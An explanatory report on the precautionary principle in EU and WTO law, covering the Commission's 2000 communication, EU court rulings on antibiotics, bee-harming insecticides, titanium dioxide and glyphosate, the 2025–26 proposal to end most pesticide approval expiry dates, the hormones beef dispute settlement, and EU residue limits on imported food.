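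The EEB objected that cost-benefit analysis works only if the cost of the damage is known, which it rarely is when precaution is needed. This is a good reason not to demand a precise figure, but the Commission does not demand one. Without putting a price on either outcome, officials could see that banning the disinfectant might kill more people than it saved. The EEB preferred to set an environmental goal first and then look for the cheapest way to reach it. Officials using that method would miss this risk, because even the cheapest way to remove a chemical may do more harm than good.

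The Commission ties the length of a measure to scientific progress, not to a fixed date. Officials should keep a measure as long as they still consider the risk too high for society and the data remain incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive, and research should continue in the meantime. For example, officials who had suspended a plastic softener in toys should lift the suspension if new tests showed that none of it reached children's mouths, but they could keep it if the tests were unclear.

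### Who must produce the evidence

Companies already carry the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. The European Commission says lawmakers may not authorise such a substance, except for tests, until someone can evaluate its risk to health with sufficient certainty.

For products that need no prior approval, the Commission would let officials shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer or importer in individual measures. For example, if an ink in children's pens were suspected of being toxic, officials could suspend its use and leave the manufacturer to produce the missing toxicity data. But the Commission refused to make this a general rule, which disappointed environmental groups.

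The EEB argued that a general rule would give companies a reason to test their products and would prevent long delays while legislators gathered proof. A company that cannot sell a product until it has tested it will usually test quickly, but applying the rule to everything would require safety studies even for chairs and pencils. The Commission's compromise avoids this burden, but officials must first notice a problem in a product that no one was required to test.

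### What the Commission says about WTO law

The European Commission maintains that its guidelines comply with WTO law. It quotes the Appellate Body's statements in the hormones case that each WTO member may choose its own level of protection and that precaution may be relevant beyond Article 5.7. But it does not mention that the Appellate Body also doubted whether countries generally accepted precaution as law and refused to let the principle override Articles 5.1 and 5.2.

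The Commission declares that precaution has become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". It cites a series of environmental treaties and the Cartagena Protocol, which governments had agreed only days earlier. These agreements show wide support for precaution in environmental policy, but they are weaker evidence of a general principle that covers food, especially as the United States and Canada had just denied that such a principle existed.

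The Commission is more careful about Article 5.7 itself, and accepts that the four conditions are cumulative. It also reasons that if governments must seek a "more objective" risk assessment, they must already have made some evaluation, however rough. In its view, the reasonable period for review covers the time needed to do the research and then reassess the risk, and a government should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse excessive delays. That standard is fair for the EU to set itself but would be harsh on a country with few laboratories.

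### How others responded in 2000

Business was fairly satisfied. The American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels had criticised the project in December but welcomed the finished paper, according to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*. Governments outside the EU were less pleased. At the end of March, Smith (2000) reported in the Financial Times on criticism from the United States, and in the same week Agence Europe's *EU guidelines on "precautionary principle" cause some mistrust within WTO* (2000) described "perplexity and distrust" in Geneva.

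The Council of national ministers endorsed the "broad lines" of the communication in a resolution that December. EU leaders attached it to the conclusions of their summit in Nice, the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions*. The ministers kept most of the guidelines but changed the emphasis in several places:

- Risk assessments must report minority opinions.
- If several measures would protect health equally well, officials should choose the one that restricts trade least, which is close to the rule in Article 5.6.
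- The urgency of a risk, as well as a lack of data, may prevent scientists from completing every step of an assessment. This partly answers Greenpeace's objection.
- Precaution is "gradually asserting itself" as a principle of international law, a more modest claim than the Commission's.

The European Parliament approved its own resolution on 14 December, according to Parltrack's *Consumer, health and environment protection*. The resolution was based on a report by the French Socialist Béatrice Patrie. CORDIS's *MEP requests clarification of precautionary principle* reported before the debate that Patrie's draft called for clearer guidelines and for the EU to use the principle whenever incomplete science left reasonable grounds for concern. This left less room for deciding not to act. Agence Europe's *EP calls on Council to adopt resolution on precautionary principal before end* (2000) reports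 that Parliament called on the Council to adopt a resolution by the end of the year, although the leaders at Nice had already published one.

### One preservative under both tests

Suppose bakers in the EU and abroad add a preservative to sliced bread to stop mould. Regulators approved it 20 years ago, based on studies that did not examine kidney tissue under a microscope. A university team now reports kidney damage in 6 of 20 rats that ate the preservative and in none of 20 that did not. The team tested a single dose, 50 times what the people who eat the most bread consume, and nobody has repeated the study. The EU is considering suspending approval of the preservative, which would keep much foreign bread off the EU market.

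| Question | The communication | Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| May the EU act on this study? | Yes, if an evaluation confirms that the risk is unclear | Probably, because the study casts doubt on the old assessment |
| Must it act? | No | No |
| May it aim for zero risk? | No | Yes |
| Must it weigh the costs? | Yes | No |
| Who must obtain the missing evidence? | Probably the manufacturer | The government must seek it |
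| How long may the suspension last? | While the data are inconclusive and the EU considers the risk too high | While the evidence is insufficient, with review in a reasonable time |

Both tests allow an early suspension because results from one high dose do not establish what happens at the doses people eat. They would both reject a suspension based only on public dislike of preservatives.

The Commission accepted that precautionary measures should not aim for zero risk, a limit that WTO law does not impose. The EU did not keep to this limit in the later hormones dispute, where it refused to accept any avoidable risk from hormones added to food.

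Without the preservative, though, more bread would go mouldy, and some moulds produce toxins that also damage kidneys. Bakers might also switch to a preservative that scientists have studied even less. If these dangers looked worse than the original one, a suspension would fail the Commission's guidelines. It could still satisfy Article 5.7, since none of the four conditions concerns the harm a measure might cause. An exporting country could use Article 5.6 to propose a lower limit on the preservative instead, but only if that limit protected Europeans as well as a suspension would.

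Now suppose that laboratories have completed a dozen good studies at several doses. Most toxicologists think the damage depends on a protein found only in rats, but a respected minority thinks people are vulnerable too. The European Commission lists "controversy on existing data" among the sources of scientific uncertainty, so its guidelines could still support a precautionary suspension. Under later WTO rulings, however, disagreement does not justify a measure under Article 5.7 if the data allow an adequate risk assessment. The EU would need to rely on Article 5.1 and a finished assessment that adopted the minority's view, and the research and review duties of Article 5.7 would not apply. The minority could support a provisional measure only by explaining why the dozen studies cannot settle whether people are at risk.

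The tests also differ if the manufacturer won't pay for a new kidney study. Under the communication, the EU could ask the company for the study and keep the suspension in place if the company decided the market was too small to justify the expense. Under Article 5.7, asking the company would be a sensible first step, but the duty to seek information belongs to the government. If the company refused, the EU would probably have to commission the study or find another source.

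Neither test sets a deadline, and both would allow the two or three years that a long study in rats requires. They could lead to different outcomes once the results arrive. If three new studies found no damage at realistic doses and a fourth found a slight effect, officials could call the data inconclusive and keep the suspension under the communication, as long as they still considered the risk too high. At the WTO, the four studies would probably permit an adequate risk assessment, which would end the EU's right to rely on Article 5.7. The EU would then have to justify the restriction under Article 5.1 or lift it.

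## How EU courts and legislation apply the principle

The Commission's communication is only guidance, but EU treaties and legislation contain binding rules on precaution. Under Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle". The same sentence adds the principles of preventing damage, correcting it at its source, and making the polluter pay. The treaty does not define any of these four principles. Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of the likely benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

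Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, applies when an assessment of the available information identifies possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may then take provisional measures while they await the information needed for a more comprehensive risk assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the EU's chosen level of health protection requires, and authorities must review them within a reasonable period.

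Much of this resembles Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, but Article 7 depends on scientific uncertainty, not on insufficient evidence. A dispute among toxicologists over good studies could therefore support a measure under Article 7 but probably not under Article 5.7. Article 7 measures apply pending further information, but the authority does not have to seek that information, as it would under Article 5.7. However, Article 7 requires proportionality, which Article 5.7 does not mention.

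European judges allowed governments to take precautionary measures well before these texts existed. Ferri (2025), in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, traces the practice to cases such as *Kaasfabriek Eyssen* (1981), in which the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch ban on an antibiotic used to preserve cheese. Nobody had shown that the antibiotic was dangerous, but UN agencies thought the question worth studying. The 1998 judgment on British beef influenced the drafting of the food law, and legislators later wrote precaution into the EU's chemicals and pesticides laws.

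### Antibiotics in animal feed

The EU courts' main test comes from *Pfizer*, a 2002 judgment of what is now the General Court. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, reach people, and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect humans. Doctors would then lose a related group of antibiotics that they needed for infections that no longer responded to other drugs.

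Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence, which later included a study of resistance spreading between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee saw no immediate risk to public health. The Council of Ministers still withdrew the EU authorisation that December, and Pfizer sued.

The court held that a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, a conjecture that has not been scientifically verified. The authority need not prove that the risk is real, but the data available when it acts must adequately support its existence. Experts must first complete as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If uncertainty or lack of time makes a full assessment impossible, the authority may still act if protection appears essential given the level of risk it has decided to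 accept.

The ministers had also departed from their own committee's advice. The court allowed this because scientific advisers do not answer to voters. But it required them to explain why they disagreed and to rely on evidence at least as authoritative as the committee's opinion. It found that the ministers had done both and upheld the ban.

On scientific questions, EU judges ask only whether the authority made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. They do not decide which scientists are right. The Appellate Body's 2008 hormones ruling gives WTO panels a similar role.

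The court does not always apply the requirement for a prior assessment strictly. In *Alpharma*, a companion case about a second antibiotic, it upheld a ban although the EU institutions had not obtained the committee's assessment of that substance. Ferri cites scholars who conclude that the judges treat uncertainty as the absence of full safety. On that reading, authorities could nearly always invoke precaution, because scientists nearly always disagree about something. But he also cites Elen Stokes, who reads the same group of judgments as demanding solid evidence of harm.

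Both readings have some support. The court accepted evidence of resistance that was far from conclusive, but it examined that evidence in such detail that critics accused it of acting as a "super-expert". A theory alone would not have been enough, but an authority with a few respectable studies and a coherent explanation of the danger has a good chance of having its measure upheld, even if its own scientists advised against it.

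### Two rulings on bees

On 17 May 2018, the General Court ruled on challenges to two sets of restrictions that the Commission had imposed in 2013 to protect bees. The first set covered three neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The plant takes up the chemical as it grows, so some of it ends up in pollen and nectar. EFSA had identified high risks to bees from some uses and lacked the data to reach a conclusion on others. The second set covered fipronil, an insecticide from a different chemical family.

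The EU had already approved all four substances, so the Commission had to show that they no longer met the approval conditions. In the neonicotinoid case, it could do this by pointing to new knowledge that undermined the earlier finding of safety. The court didn't require an exhaustive risk assessment, since precaution is meant for cases where scientists cannot complete one. It upheld the restrictions, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021.

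BASF, which made fipronil, won most of its case because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of its restrictions before imposing them. The court relied on the guideline on benefits and costs in the Commission's own communication when it annulled the measure. Ferri notes that the court described the duty to assess these effects as "a specific expression of the principle of proportionality".

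Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint about the neonicotinoids, without success. The duty is light. The Commission must know the likely effects, including economic ones, of acting and of not acting, and must take them into account. It need not quantify them if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The court found that the Commission had met this standard for the neonicotinoids but had skipped the assessment for fipronil.

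A regulator with adequate science can therefore still lose in court if it ignores how a ban will affect farmers, or how bees will be affected if farmers switch to another insecticide. But the court did not ask whether the benefits of the fipronil restrictions exceeded the costs. The Commission could in principle have done a short analysis and adopted the same restrictions again. It did not need to, because fipronil's approval had expired in 2017.

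The neonicotinoid restrictions also showed how exceptions can weaken a ban. Several governments used an emergency clause to let farmers keep sowing treated seeds. In January 2023, in a case about Belgian sugar beet, the Court of Justice ruled that governments may not use the clause for treated seeds that the EU has expressly prohibited.

### A classification that failed

The litigation over titanium dioxide shows that judges will sometimes reject the scientific basis for a measure. In 2020 the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, which required suppliers to put warnings on some products. Manufacturers and users of the powders challenged the classification. The litigation did not concern the food additive E171.

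The Commission had followed the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The committee relied heavily on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing large amounts of titanium dioxide dust. Tumours in such a study are hard to interpret if the lungs were too full of dust to clear it, because almost any dust might then do damage. The committee therefore calculated how full the lungs had been, using the density of the solid particles. But the particles clump together in the lungs into looser lumps that take up more room, so the calculation underestimated the overload.

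The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, thought the lower court had gone too far in reviewing the science. The Court nevertheless dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025 because the committee had not considered everything relevant to the calculation.

Classification identifies a hazard, so this was not strictly a dispute about a precautionary restriction. A court that defers to experts on matters of judgement may still intervene if they left out a fact that affects the result. This limit also matters for precaution, because regulators usually act on the work of committees like this one. The ruling did not affect the ban on E171 in food, because that ban rests on EFSA's separate concern about DNA damage.

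### Who benefits from deference

Ferri identifies several trends in the case law since *Pfizer*. Judges have given EU institutions wide discretion over how much protection to seek and how to achieve it. They have extended the principle well beyond the environment, above all to human health. In 2002 the General Court recognised it as a general principle of EU law. Judges have also increasingly examined precaution together with proportionality. The legal scholar Giulia Claudia Leonelli, whose work Ferri cites, finds that courts are starting to treat whether the science justified caution as secondary to whether the measure went too far, or even as part of the same question.

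The fipronil judgment fits this description. Combining the two questions makes sense because a measure can be excessive only in relation to some danger, but a court that combines them may never say clearly how much evidence of danger an authority needs.

National governments have less freedom once the EU has approved a product. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against MON 810, a genetically modified maize. The Commission initially replied that Italy had not established urgency, but Italy banned the crop that July. EFSA reported in September that it had found nothing new to justify emergency measures. Italy kept the ban and prosecuted farmers who planted the maize, among them Giorgio Fidenato. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a government may take emergency measures against an authorised modified crop only if a serious risk is evident. Article 7 of the food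 law could not lower that threshold because, as Ferri explains, the law on modified food has its own, more precise emergency clause, which takes priority over the general rule.

The ruling protects the single market from the national bans that worried the Commission in 2000. It also requires a country with a plausible but unproven concern to persuade the EU as a whole. A 2015 directive later gave Italy another way to act by letting member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety.

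EU courts defer to the institutions' decisions to approve products as well as to restrict them, so environmental groups that challenge an approval face the same difficulty that Pfizer faced when it challenged a ban. The groups have had more success accusing the Commission of ignoring a procedure than accusing it of misjudging a risk.

### Approvals that expire

Pesticide law builds precaution into the approval system, so regulators do not have to invoke the principle case by case. Under Regulation 1107/2009, the EU approves active substances, the ingredients that kill weeds, insects or fungi, and member states then authorise the products that contain them. A company must show that its substance has no harmful effect on human or animal health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. Some hazards, such as a proven ability to cause cancer, normally rule a substance out unless people's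 exposure to it would be negligible.

Approvals also expire, generally after at most 10 years for a first approval and 15 for a renewal. The limit is seven years for candidates for substitution, which are substances that regulators would like to replace with safer alternatives. It is five years for substances that do not meet the normal criteria but are needed to control a serious danger to plant health. To renew an approval, the company must submit an updated dossier that reflects newer studies and experience of actual use.

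Here a company must periodically justify its permission to sell, whereas under Article 5.7 a government must reconsider its restriction. In both cases, the decision can be corrected in light of later science.

Renewal reviews have taken widely used pesticides off the EU market. Independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council cite chlorpyrifos, mancozeb and chlorothalonil in a letter to the EU institutions (UN Human Rights Council Special Procedures, 2026). New evidence on these and other substances concerned harms including damage to developing brains, reproduction, hormones and groundwater. Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, had been on sale for decades when EFSA concluded in 2019 that it could not set a safe level of exposure. The EU refused to renew the approval and did not need to prove that the insecticide had harmed farmers or children.

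The system is also slow. If an assessment is late for reasons beyond the company's control, the Commission extends the existing approval until a decision is ready. These extensions are now common, so an approval with a ten-year limit may last considerably longer. In February 2025 the General Court ruled on extensions for three substances, including glyphosate. It held that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically and must check in each case whether the company contributed to the delay.

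### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world and the subject of the EU's longest-running pesticide dispute. In 2015 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization classified it as probably carcinogenic to people. EFSA reached the opposite conclusion later that year. They disagreed partly because the cancer agency assesses hazards, not risks, and partly because the two bodies chose and weighed the studies differently.

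The EU renewed the approval in December 2017 for five years instead of the usual maximum of 15. Meanwhile French activists had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in shops. At their trial they argued that the pesticides regulation itself violated the precautionary principle, partly because it lets companies supply the safety studies for their own products. The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

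In *Blaise* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld the regulation and gave the activists no ban, but it set out what a precautionary approval requires. Companies must prove that their products are safe, so it is natural that they pay for the tests. Authorities must then assess those tests independently, compare them with the most reliable and recent research, and not automatically prefer the company's results. They must also consider how the ingredients of a product act together. Earlier that year, the General Court had overturned EFSA's refusals to release parts of the unpublished glyphosate studies, which made it easier for outsiders to check them.

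The next review took longer than planned, and the Commission extended the approval by a year. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant classification as a carcinogen, and in July 2023 EFSA reported no critical concerns for people, animals or the environment. The Commission then renewed the approval until December 2033. Environmental groups challenged the renewal in the General Court in 2024.

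In 2025 researchers coordinated by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a large study of rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth until age two. They reported more leukaemia and other cancers, some at the daily intake the EU considers acceptable. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that ECHA's committee consulted the public on the study in March 2026 and decided on 8 September that the study did not change the 2022 conclusion. The committee expected to take some months to publish its full reasons.

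Under the *Pfizer* test, the Commission could probably have defended a restriction based on the Ramazzini study, as long as it explained why it disagreed with ECHA and considered the effects on farming. It could also defend keeping the approval, because its scientific advisers had examined the study and rejected its conclusion. As long as approvals expire, the law guarantees that somebody must make the choice again when this one runs out.

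### The proposal to end most expiry dates

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed the Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, or Omnibus X, the tenth package in a series meant to reduce bureaucracy. Its main bill would amend ten regulations, changing rules on matters from slaughterhouse reports to pesticide residues in imported food. The bill's most disputed provision would remove the time limit on approvals of most active substances in pesticides.

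The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) summarises the Commission's reasons. Renewals face long delays even though they occupy many member state staff, who are then unavailable to assess new substances. Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026) adds that the Commission wants to focus on substances that pose real risks and cut administrative costs by about 25 to 35 per cent. Supporters also hope safer alternatives will reach farmers sooner.

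Approvals would remain time-limited for candidates for substitution and for substances approved only to deal with a serious danger to plant health. For the rest, the Commission proposed targeted reassessments of particular substances and scheduled renewals of the products that contain them. It would also keep its power to review an approval at any time.

The Dutch parliament asked scientific bodies in the Netherlands, including the national academy of sciences, for an independent assessment. They concluded that without periodic re-evaluation, substances that do harm through long-term exposure would quite probably stay on the market, and they saw significant risks to health and the environment. The UN Human Rights Council Special Procedures quoted this finding in the letter of 7 October 2026 and warned that the bill would damage the rights of farmers, rural workers and their families. The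 UN experts added that the present system already has gaps, for example in testing for long-term damage to the nervous system and for the combined effects of several pesticides, and that the bill would reportedly leave these gaps open.

In September, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts had asked Parliament to pause work on the bill until it had an independent assessment. They also disputed the need for the bill. According to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), they cited a written answer in which EFSA said that a modest increase in its resources could considerably speed up work on the backlog. If that is right, the Commission could solve much of the problem without giving up renewals, although more staff at EFSA would not help the national authorities that prepare the first draft of each assessment.

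The Commission reasonably argues that a fixed timetable is a crude way to choose which substances to examine. A substance that has caused no concern can be reviewed before one that has. An expiry date also gives no protection while the Commission keeps extending it.

But officials begin a targeted reassessment only when they have a reason to choose a substance, while a renewal requires no such reason. Periodic review is most useful for finding harms that nobody suspected at the last assessment. The change could also shift the burden of proof. In a renewal, the company must show that its substance still meets the criteria. When the Commission reopened the neonicotinoid approvals before they expired, it had to show that the criteria were no longer met, and then defend its case in court for eight years. Unless targeted reassessments place the burden on the company, the bill would replace a precautionary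 rule with one that requires evidence of a problem before regulators act.

Many national governments doubted that the change would protect health and the environment as well as the existing rules do, some supported the Commission, and others preferred to lengthen the current periods. The governments settled on longer periods and agreed a negotiating position on 30 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Pesticide omnibus* (2026), a critical statement by an environmental group, gives the approval periods they chose.

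| Active substance | Current limit | Commission's proposal | Governments' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 15 years | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Most others, first approval | 10 years | Unlimited | 15 years |
| Most others, renewal | 15 years | Unlimited | 25 years |

The governments' version still requires renewal, but less often. A substance first approved in 2030 would need renewal in 2045 and 2070, instead of 2040, 2055 and 2070 under the current limits. A draft from June would also have extended existing approvals by five or ten years to give regulators time to clear the backlog.

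In Parliament, the first draft report would have given unlimited approval to a larger group of substances than the Commission proposed, according to foodwatch's *EU opens the door to forever pesticides*. By late November, members were discussing a compromise that would drop unlimited approval for most pesticides, according to DLVRADIO's *El Parlamento Europeo descarta autorizar de forma ilimitada la mayoría de los* (2026). *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (Sandin, 2026) reports that members found it hard to agree and postponed the vote.

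The news came on 24 November, the day after 52 learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries called for an independent assessment (Boursorama, *Pesticides*, 2026). That afternoon, about a thousand people marched against the bill in Strasbourg (Mao, *«Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !»*, 2026). Parliament will now vote in 2027 at the earliest, so the EU will miss its leaders' end-of-2026 deadline for the omnibus packages. Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a single text, and the existing expiry dates apply until they do.

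## How disputes over precautionary import bans end

The Omnibus bill would also change which pesticide residues imported food may contain, so it matters to foreign governments. They can complain to the WTO, but winning a case would not remove the rule. The EU lost the hormones case in 1998 and still bans hormone-treated beef. That dispute ended with a deal on market access rather than a finding about hormones.

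### What the winner can do

Once WTO members adopt a ruling against a health measure, the loser gets a reasonable period to comply. The EU had 15 months, until 13 May 1999, to bring its hormones ban into line. A government that misses its deadline can offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree, the winner may ask permission to retaliate by raising its own tariffs.

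WTO rules require retaliation to be "equivalent" to the trade the winning country is losing, and arbitrators set the figure if the two sides disagree. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European goods a year, while the EU put American losses at $53.3 million at most. The WTO's *European Communities* (1999) set the figure at $116.8 million. The arbitrators estimated what American exporters would have sold if the EU had lifted the ban on time, then subtracted what they could expect to sell with the ban in place.

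| Yearly US exports to the EU | High-quality beef | Edible offal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ban | $56.5 million | $90.4 million |
| With the ban | $23.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Loss, after a 5 per cent deduction for offal used in pet food | $32.7 million | $84.1 million |

Most of the loss was in offal, such as livers and tongues. Losses on high-quality beef were smaller because, even without the ban, the EU would have admitted only 11,500 tonnes a year from the United States and Canada at a reduced tariff and charged a prohibitive tariff on the rest. The arbitrators refused to add $20.1 million for offal sales that American marketing campaigns might have won, because they thought the claim too speculative.

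The same three arbitrators decided Canada's claim in a second WTO decision titled *European Communities* (1999). Canada asked for 75 million Canadian dollars a year, the EU conceded at most 3.5 million, and the arbitrators allowed 11.3 million.

### From sanctions to a beef quota

Both countries imposed duties of 100 per cent that summer. The arbitrators had no say over which products the United States chose from its list, and it chose Roquefort, truffles and mustard, among others. Retaliation is meant to make exporters who have nothing to do with the dispute press their own government to comply. In this case, some of them blamed the United States instead. In August 1999, French farmers whose sheep's milk went into Roquefort, led by José Bové, dismantled a half-built McDonald's in protest at the American duty.

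The EU claimed in 2003 that its new directive complied with the ruling, but the 2008 appeal left the sanctions in place. Susan Schwab, the US Trade Representative, said governments in the EU's position must do more than "simply claim compliance", the Manitoba Co-operator reported.

WTO rules also let retaliation end through a "mutually satisfactory solution", which need not involve withdrawing the measure. The EU and the United States reached one in a May 2009 memorandum. The EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for high-quality beef from cattle never given growth hormones, and the United States reduced its sanctions. In a second phase, starting in August 2012, the EU was to raise the quota to 45,000 tonnes and the United States was to suspend the remaining duties. Canada signed a similar memorandum in 2011, which brought the total to 48,200 tonnes.

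The American duties ended earlier than planned because Gilda Industries, a Florida company that imported toasted bread from Spain, sued for a refund. In 2010 a US appeals court held that the duties had lapsed in July 2007. American law ends such duties after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue, and none had asked. The US government formally ended the duties in May 2011.

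The quota was open to any country that could meet its conditions, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina came to fill much of it. American ranchers complained that they were losing what they had bargained for, and in December 2016 the US government began moving to restore the sanctions. An agreement in August 2019 resolved the dispute by reserving part of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States. The US share began at 18,500 tonnes in 2020 and was due to reach 35,000 tonnes in 2026.

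The EU therefore kept its ban, but its exporters faced the duties and its beef farmers later faced more competition. The settlement gave ranchers who raise cattle without hormones a market, but it did nothing for those who use hormones and did not resolve whether the ban was justified. In 2003 the EU described its ban on five of the hormones as provisional, and that ban is still in force. Under Article 5.7, an exporting country could ask what research the EU has done since then and when it last reviewed the ban, but the settlement left the two countries most likely to ask with little reason to do so.

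### Appeals that nobody can hear

The hormones sanctions rested on a final ruling, which is harder to obtain now that the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. The United States blocked new appointments because it believed the body had exceeded its powers, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. An appeal now stops WTO members from adopting the panel's report, and without an adopted report the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

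Two disputes in Latin America show how much depends on whether the losing country accepts the ruling. Costa Rica restricted Mexican avocados to keep out a plant disease, lost before a panel in 2022, and accepted the result. In December 2024, a panel ruled in Costa Rica's favor against Panama's restrictions on Costa Rican strawberries, pineapples, meat and dairy products. Panama appealed the following month, and the case has been unresolved since.

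Costa Rica and Mexico both belong to the arbitration arrangement that the EU and others set up in 2020, so Costa Rica could have appealed to arbitrators but could not have blocked the ruling by appealing. Panama does not belong to it. Canada, Brazil and Australia do, so they could get a binding decision on a European food rule. The United States has not joined, so if it won a case against the EU, the EU could block the ruling by appealing. EU law has also allowed the EU, since 2021, to retaliate against a country that appeals to the empty tribunal and refuses arbitration.

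### Complaints in committee

Governments take most of their complaints about health rules to the WTO's SPS Committee, which includes every WTO member and meets three times a year. A government that objects to another's rule raises a "specific trade concern", other exporters may join in, and the importing country replies. The committee does not rule on who is right. Members must also notify the WTO of most planned rules that depart from international standards, which lets exporters object while the text can still change. The EU notified the Omnibus bill on 29 January 2026 and took comments from other governments until 30 March.

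The committee took up 78 trade concerns at its meeting of 4 to 6 November 2026 (WTO, 2026). Only five were new, including one about EU residue limits for certain pesticides and another about EU limits on copper in century eggs, a preserved Chinese delicacy. *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that the number of concerns had risen from 71 in November 2025 to 76 in March and 79 in June.

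Of the 640 concerns that members had raised since 1995, excluding the five new ones, members have reported 326 as resolved and 75 as partly resolved. Together these make up 63 per cent, even though the body that hears the concerns cannot order members to act. But the figure depends on what governments tell the WTO Secretariat. In 2026 the Secretariat asked 39 members about concerns that they had stopped raising, and 25 replied. The figure also does not show whether the importing country changed its rule or the exporter came to accept it.

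A committee is probably best at fixing measures that nobody much wants to defend, such as an unclear certificate requirement or a years-long delay in granting an approval. It is less likely to settle a dispute about how much risk to accept, and the dispute over pesticide residues has become one about whose environment a government may protect.

### Residue limits for the sake of bees

In 2013 the EU restricted neonicotinoids including clothianidin and thiamethoxam after EFSA identified high risks to bees. It banned outdoor use of these two in 2018, according to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *EU MRL Reduction for Clothianidin and Thiamethoxam*. Farmers in many other countries still use them, and the EU continued to accept their crops if the residues were small enough. In 2015 Codex adopted new maximum residue levels for both substances. EFSA concluded that these levels were safe for European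 consumers, and the EU copied them into EU law in 2017, according to the text of the later regulation in BOE, Spain's official gazette.

In February 2023 the Commission reversed this in Regulation 2023/334, which cut the limits to the lowest amount that laboratories can reliably measure, which officials call "technical zero". The usual default in EU law is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The new limits apply to both European and imported food. They took effect in March 2026, after exporters had been given three years to adapt. A Commission statement on a University of Reading page describes this as the first time the EU had lowered residue limits to address the decline of pollinators.

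The EU cannot forbid a farmer in Brazil from using clothianidin, but it can make the farmer choose between using the insecticide and selling to the European market. A residue limit is an imprecise way to protect bees, however. A crop grown from treated seed may contain no measurable residue at harvest even though bees were exposed to the insecticide in its pollen, and tomatoes from a closed greenhouse could exceed the limit even though no wild bee came near them.

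The Omnibus bill would extend the approach to other substances. At present the EU can grant an import tolerance for a pesticide that it does not approve, as long as the residue is safe to eat. The Commission has proposed that limits based on Codex standards or foreign farming practice could fall to technical zero for the most hazardous of these pesticides. The text, as the Council of the EU published it, covers two groups:

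- substances that may harm people by causing cancer, damaging genes or reproduction, or disrupting hormones
- substances that persist and build up in the environment, or disrupt the hormones of wildlife

The Brussels Times reports that national governments want to add pesticides whose use poses unacceptable risks to honeybees or groundwater. That would make the reasoning behind the 2023 regulation a general rule.

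### The exporters' case and the EU's

Exporters argue that these rules have nothing to do with food safety. For the two neonicotinoids, the EU's own assessor had found the earlier limits safe for consumers. *EU Proposes to Reduce MRLs to Limit of Quantification for Pesticides* (De Belder, 2026), a US Department of Agriculture staff report, makes a similar complaint about the Omnibus. It says the bill would bring a consideration other than risk into decisions on residues and does not appear to be consistent with WTO rules. It estimates that the change could affect more than $5.4 billion a year in American exports, including soybeans, maize and tree nuts. This figure is the value of trade in those products, not a forecast of losses, which would depend on which pesticides lose their tolerances and how easily farmers can replace them.

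They also object to the EU deciding how people farm elsewhere. Open Access Government's *Global challenges and unilateral trade measures* (2024) calls the 2023 regulation a "textbook example" of a unilateral measure that reaches beyond the EU's borders, and argues that governments should deal with global problems together. A pesticide that is a poor choice in Belgium may be a reasonable one in a tropical country with more pests and different alternatives. Regulators there have usually assessed it for local conditions, whereas EFSA has not.

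The British farmers' union, the NFU, also disputes the ecological evidence. Its *EU proposes import ban on products containing neonicotinoid residues* says that 19 countries have raised objections at the WTO and argues that there is no compelling evidence that neonicotinoids cause widespread declines in pollinators. This contradicts EFSA less directly than it seems to, because a pesticide can endanger the bees that feed on a treated field without being a main cause of the decline of bees across a continent. But the EU justifies the import rule by the wider decline, so it also needs evidence about that decline.

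The EU answers that some environmental damage concerns everyone. The Commission argues that persistent chemicals and hormone disruptors harm whole ecosystems, causing problems that are "of a global nature" and connected with EU territory. If the EU bans a pesticide at home but imports the same crop grown with it, some of the harm moves abroad.

European farmers make the related argument that it is unfair to have to compete with growers who can use cheaper or more effective chemicals. The Commission said that keeping out food treated with the most hazardous banned pesticides would create a "level playing field for consumers and farmers alike" (*EU Commission sets out plan to simplify food rules*, Food Safety News, 2025).

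The environmental argument is stronger than the competitiveness argument. Protecting farmers from cheaper competition is an understandable aim, but the SPS Agreement was meant to stop governments from pursuing it through health rules. The more often the Commission mentions competitiveness, the more easily an exporter can argue that the concern for bees is a pretext.

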